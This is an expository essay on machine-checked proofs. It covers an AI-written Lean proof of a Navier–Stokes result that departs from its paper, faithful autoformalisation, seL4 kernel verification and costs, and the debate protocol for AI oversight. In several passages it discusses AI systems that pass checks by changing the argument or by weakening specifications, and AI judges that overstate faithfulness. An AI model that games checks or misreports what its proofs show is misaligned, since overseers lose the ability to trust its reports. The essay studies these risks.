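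A proof that nobody understands would be enough to show that a precisely stated safety claim about one fixed system follows from its assumptions. It would be less useful once the system changed. If a developer retrained its model, for example, the theorem to prove would be different, and nobody could tell in advance which parts of the old proof still applied. Even with the theorem unchanged, the Fermat proof needed repairs when Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib. Of its 29,511 proof files, 7,620 changed, and 5,672 of those needed individual attention.

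## The Navier–Stokes proof and its differing Lean version

When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, there was no written version to compare it with. OpenAI had released both a paper and a Lean proof in September 2026, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that the Lean proof follows a different argument in places. The Lean proof therefore shows that the theorem is true without showing that the paper's argument is correct.

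### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If v is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force, then

∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = νΔv − ∇p + f,

and the fluid is also incompressible. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for settling whether a motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth. Its official text lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Statements A and B are that smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force, either in the whole of space or in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts for all time.

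According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's system proved C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives a vortex that shrinks and stretches "like spaghetti" while it speeds up. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) gives the exact theorem. For every ν > 0 there is a smooth force, acting in a bounded region for a limited time, and a solution that stays smooth until time 1. The solution's energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed grows without limit as time 1 approaches. The individual terms of the equation also grow without limit, but they cancel closely enough to leave a smooth force.

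The theorem leaves A and B open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the version with a force much easier and less interesting. In November, Alpöge posted a proof that blow-up can also happen without a force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but he did not release the proof's numerical part.

A group of about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's written proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify about 230,000 lines of Lean. According to its description, the code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, proves C and D for every positive viscosity. This requires both finding a solution that blows up and ruling out a second solution, with the same initial conditions and force, that stays smooth.

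Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the official one. For example, to check Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a separate formalisation of the four statements, a reader has to compare its conditions on the starting velocity, force, pressure and energy with the official text. The reader also has to know some peculiarities of Lean. One is that Mathlib sets a function's derivative to zero wherever no derivative exists, so a jagged velocity field could count as incompressible. The definitions rule this out by separately requiring the velocity to be smooth. The official text also needed corrections, including the condition that the pressure must be periodic in the periodic version.

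### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is about functions on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined. Given a function F with average zero, it solves the equation Nφ = F, where Nφ is the rate of change of φ in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). It then bounds the derivatives of φ by those of F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. Bastounis and colleagues found these two bounds:

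- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The paper needs four more derivatives of F than of φ, and the Lean code needs five. These numbers come from solving the equation with F written as a sum of waves, one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂). Up to a constant factor, solving the equation divides each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which is nonzero unless k = (0, 0), because √2 is irrational, but can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, so that wave becomes about 34 times larger. In general, each wave grows by a factor of at most a constant times 1 + |k|.

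The next step is to count powers of 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ contributes m powers, and the division contributes one more. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as the power −(m + 4). The total power is therefore m + 1 − (m + 4) = −3. The number of waves with |k| close to R is proportional to R, so the sum over all waves behaves like the sum of R × R⁻³ = 1/R², which converges. With only m + 3 derivatives, it would behave like the sum of 1/R, which diverges. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than necessary and gets the power −4.

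The paper's bound follows from a short calculation, provided its estimate for the small divisors is right, but the Lean theorems that Bastounis and colleagues examined prove only the weaker bound. The difference does not affect the main theorem, because its functions are smooth and so have as many derivatives as the proof needs. The Lean proof uses five. But the difference could affect a mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 for a function with only four derivatives to spare and assumes that Lean has checked the lemma.

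### A different bound for the pressure

The other example is from the argument that rules out a second solution. Let w be the difference between the velocities of two solutions and π the difference between their pressures. To show that w is zero, the paper looks at a ball of radius R and bounds the contribution of π near its edge. Let B measure the size of w around the ball and A the size of its gradient. With C again standing for a constant, the two bounds are:

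- Paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree, but the first terms differ, and A appears only in the Lean version. The paper has an inequality that bounds B in terms of A but none that bounds A in terms of B, so one cannot remove A and recover the paper's bound.

The proofs differ in how they handle the pressure, which depends on the velocities through Riesz transforms, operations that multiply each wave in a function by a factor of size at most 1. It is easy to show that such an operation cannot increase the integral of a function's square. The paper instead measures functions by the integral of their 3/2 power, which requires citing a theorem. The Lean proof uses squares, which requires a derivative of w, and this is where A comes from. GPT-6 Astra may have chosen this route because the cited theorem would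 have been harder to formalise.

In one respect the Lean version is stronger, since its bound holds at every time and the paper's only at almost every time.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes their objection as a dispute about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but both examples are about intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues also expect to find similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but have not examined it closely.

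### A wrong proof translated into a right one

Bastounis and colleagues also give a much simpler example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. They gave GPT-6 Astra the following proof that p(x) ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean:

The roots are −1 (twice) and 1 (once), so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is at least 0 because both factors are.

This proof has two mistakes. Its factorisation is wrong, because the product is −1 at x = 0 but p(0) = 1. It also treats both factors as nonnegative, but x − 1 is negative when x < 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), whose factors are both nonnegative for x ≥ −1. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the correct roots, so a user who only checked whether the Lean proof compiled could conclude that the original argument was fine.

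A correct argument can also be missing from the Lean version. For a symmetric matrix A with entries aᵢⱼ, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is at least 0. Bastounis and colleagues supplied a proof that first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips this step. It writes the diagonal sum as the sum of all aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, which is a sum of squares because aⱼᵢ = aᵢⱼ.

Such changes are likely whenever compiling is the only test. The AI system drafts Lean code, tries to compile it and revises it until the kernel accepts it. If the written argument contains a real mistake, the system can only succeed by departing from that argument. Translating the Lean code back into English does not solve the problem, because someone would still have to compare the translation with the original argument.

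A successful check of the Lean version shows that the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is right. It is only weak evidence that the written proof is correct, because a true theorem can have wrong proofs.

The de Bruijn factor is also harder to interpret when the two proofs differ. OpenAI's paper has at least 123 pages, since the pressure bound is on page 123. At 40 lines a page, that is at least 4,920 lines, so D is at most about 47. But the paper and the Lean version use partly different arguments, and a change of argument can affect the length considerably, as it did for Landau's Satz 27. We can't infer from this how much the paper's own argument would grow if someone translated it faithfully.

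### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematics faithfully is even harder, because a text can rest on a hidden assumption that no program can check.

Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a textbook whose author has a numbered list of polynomials. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. They say a faithful translator has to translate the passage if n exists and refuse if it doesn't.

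They prove that if k is at least 9, no program can decide this correctly for every polynomial on the list. Even for a single value of n, deciding whether such an equation has a solution is in general as hard as the halting problem. With an oracle for that question, one could try n = 0, 1, 2, … until reaching an equation with no solution, but if there were no such n, the search would go on forever. The theorem shows that no cleverer method avoids this. More complicated definitions make the decision harder without limit, which is why they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

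Lean does not catch the mistake either. If p(n, x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − n, then every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the number in the definition does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean takes n = 0 and r = 1 and accepts the proof.

The theorem has little bearing on how often translators will fail on ordinary texts. It shows that no single method works for every polynomial, but some polynomials, such as x₁ + x₂ − n, are easy. Similarly, no program can decide every question in arithmetic, but people and AI systems still prove theorems about it. A mathematician who defines "the smallest n such that …" is also normally expected to show that such an n exists. If the text doesn't show this, a translator can stop and ask.

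It's also doubtful that a translator has to decide whether n exists. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) treats faithfulness as independent of whether a statement is true or its proof succeeds, and allows the verdict "not decidable". By that standard, a translator could state explicitly that "there is an n such that …" and leave the proof blank. Bastounis and colleagues get their result because they want a translation that compiles as a finished, checked text.

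*Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026), a set of lecture notes, lists six formal readings of the expression ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx, including a Riemann integral, a Lebesgue integral and a statement about antiderivatives. Choosing the wrong reading can change a theorem, but the context usually shows which one the author meant. Ambiguity does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, since "m + 4" has only one meaning. Those mismatches came from a procedure that tested only whether the code compiled, and developers can change that procedure. The default value of 0 is a more practical concern, because an assumption that something exists can disappear from a Lean text without causing an error.

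### Buzzard's four questions

On his blog Xena, Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Which axioms does the proof use?
4. Do independent kernels accept it?

Computers can answer the last three, as they did for the Riemann proof. The first usually needs a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics. Buzzard gives this attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem:

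```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It is false, because ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it, so the first person to try would find the mistake.

A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. An early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of prime numbers, used a definition of "prime" that no number satisfied. Isabelle accepted the proof because any statement is true of every member of an empty set. Checking whether 7 met the definition would have exposed the error. DeDeo and Duede retell the case in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* and report that formalisers now test definitions on examples to guard against such errors.

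Some statements are too long to check quickly. The Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems, takes over 10,000 lines to state because Mathlib lacks several of the concepts it uses. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the crucial definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Mathlib still lacks most of these groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the new definitions carefully.

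He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some errors. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But a definition that is too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. If one entry accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial.

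A formal statement can also be correct but express a theorem other than the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13 per cent, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the title could assume that it does.

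Lean's Comparator tool can automate part of this check by comparing the finished code with a separate file that holds the intended statement, much as volunteers did for the Riemann proof. If that file leaves a definition for the AI system to fill in, the tool's documentation requires a further check, possibly by a human. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a wager that within a year a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and that experienced Lean users will miss the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean itself.

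### Does a good proof need a formal counterpart?

Philosophers have argued for decades over how informal proofs relate to formal ones. According to what DeDeo and Duede call the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if it indicates that a corresponding formal proof could be produced. Saunders Mac Lane and Jeremy Avigad, among others, have defended versions of this view. Critics such as Yehuda Rav reply that much of a proof's value lies in its ideas and methods, which a chain of formal steps does not capture.

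DeDeo and Duede object that both sides take the word "corresponding" for granted. If any formal proof of the same theorem will do, the wrong proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 counts as correct. So the Standard View needs a closer relation between the two proofs, and they propose two conditions:

- **Adequate representation:** the formal statement and its definitions express what the informal theorem means.
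- **Tracking:** each informal step matches one or more formal steps, and the steps depend on one another in the same way.

The formal proof may reorder steps or split them up. The Isabelle proof with no primes tracked its source but did not represent the theorem. OpenAI's proof is roughly the reverse, since nobody has found a fault in the formal statement but the Lean proof fails to track the paper in at least two places.

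Their example shows how hard it can be to judge tracking. It is a version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose that N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M. The next step is "Therefore M is prime", which contradicts the choice of N. DeDeo and Duede call this step wrong, and it is invalid in general, since N = 5 gives M = 121 = 11 × 11. But under the proof's assumption that there are no primes above N, M has no prime factor smaller than itself, so it must be prime. A Lean proof could include this reasoning, and whether that would repair the original or only fill a gap depends on what the original's author had in mind.

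Lean's kernel cannot help check whether a Lean proof tracks the written one. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, Euclid proves that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides by assuming that one side is longer, cutting it at a point and deriving a contradiction. A Lean proof can instead use the triangle's symmetry and follow none of his steps.

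Some newer systems therefore test separately whether the Lean proof follows the original. *AIProver* (2026) requires every intermediate lemma to appear in the Lean code and the main proof to use it where the original does. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores each formal statement against the step it is meant to check. A statement fails if it expresses the converse or assumes the conclusion, even if it scores well otherwise.

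Both systems rely on AI models as judges, and such judges can miss a lot. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, after checking faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one book for which Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements were formalised, and could not find a single accurate one. AI models seem more useful for finding specific mismatches. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to find each of the two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, and Bastounis and colleagues could then trace them by hand.

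Whether a Lean proof tracks the written one matters most to people who want to reuse the written reasoning, including engineers who rely on a written safety argument when they change a system. Suppose a company argues in writing that its gateway recognises and blocks customer records. An AI system formalises the argument, but the Lean proof uses a different fact, that the gateway only passes messages too short to hold a record. An engineer who has read only the written argument later raises the length limit. The Lean proof no longer applies to the system, and nobody has checked whether the gateway recognises every record.

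## The seL4 operating system kernel

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, where a single bug can do any amount of damage. (In this section, "kernel" always means the operating system's kernel, not a proof assistant's.) It is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept this privileged code as small as they could. It handles threads, messages, memory and access rights, and leaves device drivers and everything else to ordinary programs. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed an Isabelle proof that seL4's C code does what an abstract specification says it should. Nobody ever wrote an informal proof that seL4 works, so readers can't compare the Isabelle proof with one, as they could compare the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes with a paper.

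### What the team proved

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe four versions of the kernel, from the most abstract to the most concrete:

1. The abstract specification states in logical terms what each system call does, without saying how.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generates it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
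3. The C code is a fast version that the team wrote by hand.
4. The binary is the machine code that the processor runs.

A refinement proof shows that each version does only what the version above it allows. For example, a specification might let the kernel run any thread that is ready, while the code always takes the first one in a queue. The proof implies that, if the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or overruns a buffer.

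About 80 per cent of the effort in the first refinement proof, between the two specifications, went into invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every system call. The team proved more than 150 of them. One is that if object x refers to object y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x. The kernel relies on this when it deletes y, because it has to find and clear every remaining reference to y. Every kernel operation has to preserve this invariant, including operations unrelated to deletion.

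The team proved the security properties later. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means that it cannot read data without permission. Proving integrity for the abstract specification took about seven person-months, and the refinement proofs extended the result to the C code.

Proving confidentiality took about 41 person-months, partly because refinement does not automatically preserve it. Suppose a specification allows a system call to return either 0 or 1. Code that leaks one bit of another program's password through that return value still satisfies the specification. The team therefore had to rewrite the abstract specification to remove such choices.

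These theorems hold whatever code the untrusted program runs, which makes them interesting for AI systems. The company in the earlier example could run its coding agent on seL4 and give it permission to send messages only to the gateway. The kernel's proof would then cover the agent even if nobody understood the model inside it. For instance, the proof would rule out the agent overwriting the gateway's memory, but it would not show that the gateway can recognise a customer record.

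*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports some practical evidence that this kind of isolation works. In a test on an autonomous Boeing helicopter whose mission computer ran seL4, professional attackers were given full control of a Linux system running on top of the kernel but could not break out of that system. They had succeeded against earlier versions of the test vehicles without seL4.

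### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. An automatic tool later removed most of this assumption by comparing the C code with the binary, function by function, though one now has to trust the tool instead. In 2014 the tool worked for code compiled at a moderate level of optimisation, except for a few functions that deal directly with the hardware. At the higher level normally used for seL4, it succeeded for only 214 of 266 functions.

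Other assumptions remained:

- The hardware works as its manufacturer describes.
- About 600 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct.
- The 1,200 lines that start the kernel leave it in a proper state.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores memory addresses.

The model also leaves out time, so the confidentiality theorem doesn't rule out timing channels, in which one program signals to another by making it run slower or faster.

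The hardware assumption failed at least once. In the formal model, an interrupt that the kernel has switched off never arrives, so code to handle one is unnecessary and should be removed. On one development board, however, such interrupts arrived frequently. The team could change the model to allow for them only because somebody had noticed the problem.

seL4's developers still run functional and performance tests for reasons like this, including tests of code that the proof takes on trust.

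### Why 20 to 1 is not a de Bruijn factor

Papers often summarise the project as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C. Gernot Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, objects to both numbers in his microkerneldude blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). Tools generated some of the proof, and people wrote about 165,000 lines. The 20 person-years also include work on general tools and libraries that other projects can reuse.

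| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Checking the binary | 2 |

With Heiser's figures, the proof-to-code ratio is

165,000 / 8,500 ≈ 19.

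*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts all 200,000 lines as hand-written and says the proof covers 7,500 lines of C, a ratio of about 27. By 2017 the proofs had grown to over 600,000 lines for a kernel of about 10,000, a ratio of about 60. The kernel was only slightly larger, but the team had proved much more about it.

None of these ratios is a de Bruijn factor, because the C code is the subject of the theorem, not an informal proof of it. Dividing by the length of the code is like dividing the length of a proof about hypercubes by the length of the definition of a hypercube. Dividing by the length of the abstract specification doesn't give a de Bruijn factor either, because the specification is part of the theorem's statement.

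We can only guess how long an informal proof would have been. If the de Bruijn factor were 4, as it is for Landau's textbook, the informal proof would have had about 41,000 lines, or 1,000 printed pages. Few people would have read 1,000 pages of checks that list operations preserve lists, and those who did could easily have missed a mistake.

Heiser's main complaint is that the ratio doesn't account for how strong the specification is. For example, one could prove only that a sorting function's output is in order and has the right length, but a function that turns every list of three numbers into [0, 1, 2] would pass. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input would still allow a function to turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. The full specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each added requirement makes the proof longer, even though the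 code stays the same.

### Proofs that grow with the square of the statement

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for a better predictor of proof length than code size. They examined 15,018 lemmas from six Isabelle projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof. For each lemma, they counted the definitions needed to state it, including any that those definitions use. They compared this count with the number of lines needed to prove the lemma, including the proofs of any other lemmas it relies on from the same project. Proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size.

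Matichuk's doctoral thesis, *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), gives the details. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in proof size that the fitted curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Project | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4: invariants | 2,790 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| seL4: refinement between the specifications | 4,143 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
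| seL4: integrity | 724 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| seL4: confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| JinjaThreads, a dialect of Java | 5,215 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| A program that solves logic puzzles (a SAT solver) | 481 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The idealised size leaves out definitions that a lemma mentions but whose content its proof never uses. Some confidentiality lemmas, for example, mention the whole abstract specification but state a fact that would hold for any specification. Counting the specification makes these lemmas look enormous even though their proofs are very short, which explains the 0.15.

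One would expect quadratic growth if most of the work is checking that each operation preserves each invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 checks, and one with 20 of each needs 400.

The idealised size cannot be used to forecast proof length, because nobody can calculate it until the proof is finished. The raw size can be used, but it fits less well. The 15,018 data points are also not independent, because lemmas in one project share many of the same definitions and supporting lemmas. The study did not include the proof about the C code, and estimating proof length from code size also relies on an earlier finding that the length of seL4's specification grows in proportion to its code.

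The quadratic pattern does not extend to mathematics in general. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state but has a very long proof. Blanchette and colleagues fitted quadratic curves to projects in Isabelle's archive, and many of the fits were poor. According to Klein and colleagues, proofs about software were the best represented among the good fits.

The finding is also compatible with de Bruijn's belief that the ratio of formal to informal length stays constant. An informal proof about a kernel would have to check every invariant against every operation too, so it might grow as fast as the formal one.

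### The price of doubling a specification

If proof size is exactly proportional to the square of the specification's size, doubling the specification makes the proof four times as long. The fitted curves have other terms too, but they barely change this. For the invariants, the curve is

lines = 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4,

where x is the idealised size. The project's main theorem has x = 949, which gives about 34,900 lines, fairly close to the actual 32,214. Doubling x to 1,898 gives about 147,600 lines, or 4.2 times as many. The same calculation for the refinement between the specifications gives 3.9.

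An earlier study of seL4 found that working time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. So a kernel with twice the specification and twice the code would need roughly this much:

| | seL4 | Twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of C | 8,500 | 17,000 |
| Hand-written lines of proof | 165,000 | 660,000 |
| Person-years for the proof | 11 | 44 |
| Proof-to-code ratio | 19 | 39 |

The ratio doubles, so it can't be used to compare a small system with a large one. Heiser's figures for four verified systems, with sizes in thousands of lines, show how misleading such a comparison can be.

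| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof / code | Proof / specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

By the usual ratio, seL4's proof looks three times as laborious as SeKVM's, but dividing by the square of the specification's size puts seL4 slightly ahead. Heiser has an interest in this comparison, and four systems are too few to confirm a quadratic law. Ironclad does best on both measures, but its developers used a tool that finds much of the proof automatically. Heiser thinks such tools cannot yet handle a specification as complex as seL4's.

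Splitting a system into independent parts should reduce the proof effort. Two separate kernels of seL4's size would take 22 person-years to verify, plus the time needed to prove that they work together, instead of 44 for one kernel twice the size. But Heiser doubts that anyone could split seL4 itself, since in a microkernel "almost everything is connected to everything else". The team's experience supports him. Adding a new kind of access right that expires after one use affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about one person-year, 17 per cent of the original effort.

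### Where verified software still has bugs

The seL4 team found 160 bugs in the C code. They found 16 through testing and student projects before its verification had properly begun, and the other 144 through verification. Many were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero. Some of these slips could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

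To see what survives verification, Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each lets several computers keep shared data consistent even when messages arrive late or out of order. The search turned up 16 bugs:

- **Assumptions:** 11 were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In one case, an incomplete log file could crash a server while it was restarting.
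- **Specifications:** Three were in the specifications, which promised less than users would expect.
- **Tools:** Two were in the verification tools. One of these could treat a crash of the prover as a successful proof.

They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although protocol mistakes are common in unverified systems of this kind. Tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, gave a similar result. Researchers used about six years of processor time to test it with randomly generated programs, and as of early 2011 it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find wrongly compiled code.

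The proofs therefore seem to provide the guarantees they were meant to. Of the 16 bugs, 14 concern whether the specification matches what its writers intended or whether the assumptions hold, which a proof assistant cannot settle. A longer proof of the same theorem would not have caught these 14.

### Software proofs written by AI

Matichuk estimated that a program of 100,000 lines might need tens of millions of lines of proof. When he wrote this in 2018, seL4 had about 10,000 lines of code and 500,000 of proof, so a program ten times as large would need 100 times as much proof, or 50 million lines. At seL4's rate of 15,000 lines per person-year, that would take more than 3,000 person-years.

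Writing 50 million lines of proof would take about six weeks at the pace of Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. This estimate is optimistic because that theorem already had a proof, whereas somebody would have to discover the invariants for a new kernel. Still, the length of the proof alone no longer rules out such a project.

Tests on software began with much smaller programs. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, so these rates don't show which language is easiest. Each task included the specification, so the models did not have to work out what the program was for.

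In 2026 Leonardo de Moura described a larger example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* An AI agent had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This specification is easy to understand but weak, because a program that copies its input without compressing it would also satisfy it.

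seL4's specification asks for far more, and writing it was still cheap. The abstract specification took about four person-months, less than 2 per cent of the effort for the correctness proof. It wasn't right the first time, though. The first refinement proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these changes had to do with bugs. Each time the proof failed, people had to decide whether the specification or the design was wrong. An AI system that is free to change both could get its proof accepted by weakening the specification, so someone would still have to review each of those changes.

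## The debate theorem, an AI safety result proved in Lean

seL4's security proofs hold for any program that runs on the kernel, including an AI system that nobody understands, but they say nothing about whether the system's answers are right. Debate is a proposal for checking answers that are too long or too difficult for a person to check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which of them wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested the idea in 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the side with the right answer can usually win, however long the argument is, while the judge checks only one step of it. Irving formalised their main theorem in Lean.

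### One disputed step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI system, A, searches the literature, drops the studies with clear flaws and combines the rest. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of human judgement, and the work may involve thousands of such judgements. A second system, B, goes through A's steps and can challenge one. Human raters judge only the step that B challenges.

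In the simplest version, each question has a definite answer. A writes out all T steps of its work, B names one step, and the judge checks only that step, so the judge's effort hardly depends on T. If A's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by redoing the work.

Computer scientists already knew how a weak verifier can check a powerful system's calculations by questioning that system alone. But those methods need an exact description of the calculation, and nobody has one for human judgement. The best-known theorems about these methods also fail when the calculation can query a black box. Debate avoids this problem by adding a second system that competes with the first.

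### What the theorem says

The theorem uses four definitions:

- **Oracle:** a black box O that answers yes-or-no questions. It stands for human judgement. Because people disagree, O answers yes to each question with a fixed probability, independently each time. If three quarters of raters think a study is flawed, that probability is 3/4.
- **Lipschitz machine:** a machine M is a procedure that can flip coins and consult O. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for any other oracle O′ and any input, switching from O to O′ changes the probability that M outputs 1 by less than K times the largest difference between O and O′ on any single question.
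- **Completeness:** the probability that A wins when the right answer is yes and A plays honestly, whatever B does.
- **Soundness:** the highest probability with which A can win when the right answer is no and B plays honestly, whatever A does.

The Lipschitz condition excludes procedures that are too sensitive to small errors. Suppose M asks 100 people a question and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the report is wrong about 43 per cent of the time, so K must be at least 43. If M instead picks one of the 100 at random and reports that person's answer, the report is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

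Now suppose a K-Lipschitz machine M solves a yes-or-no problem in T steps, with questions to O of length l. "Solves" means that M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 if the right answer is yes and below 1/3 if it is no. Then there is a debate protocol with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5 in which, up to constant factors,

- an honest debater needs time K²T log T,
- the judge needs time K² + l log T, and
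- the judge asks K² questions of real people.

The protocol uses cross-examination, in which participants can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. A dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict raises the honest side's chance of winning from 60 per cent to about 98 per cent.

For a fixed K, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, but with the constants in the paper, the judge needs about 20 million of them when K is 1. The proof only requires a number that doesn't depend on T, and a more careful analysis could presumably lower it. Every machine with T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, but the judge would then need about T² judgements, more than the T steps it takes to run M directly. The theorem therefore helps only if K is well below √T.

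### Why small lies should not add up

Each round produces one bit. A first states the probability that the bit is 1, given the bits so far. A and B then each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, add the two and drop the whole-number part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The bit is 1 if the result is no larger than A's probability. As long as one debater chooses at random, the result is random too, so the other cannot influence it.

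B can stop the debate and challenge A's probability. The judge then asks many people the question and rules for A if the fraction who answer yes is within 1/(4d) of the probability A stated, where d is 150K. If B never challenges, the last bit determines the winner.

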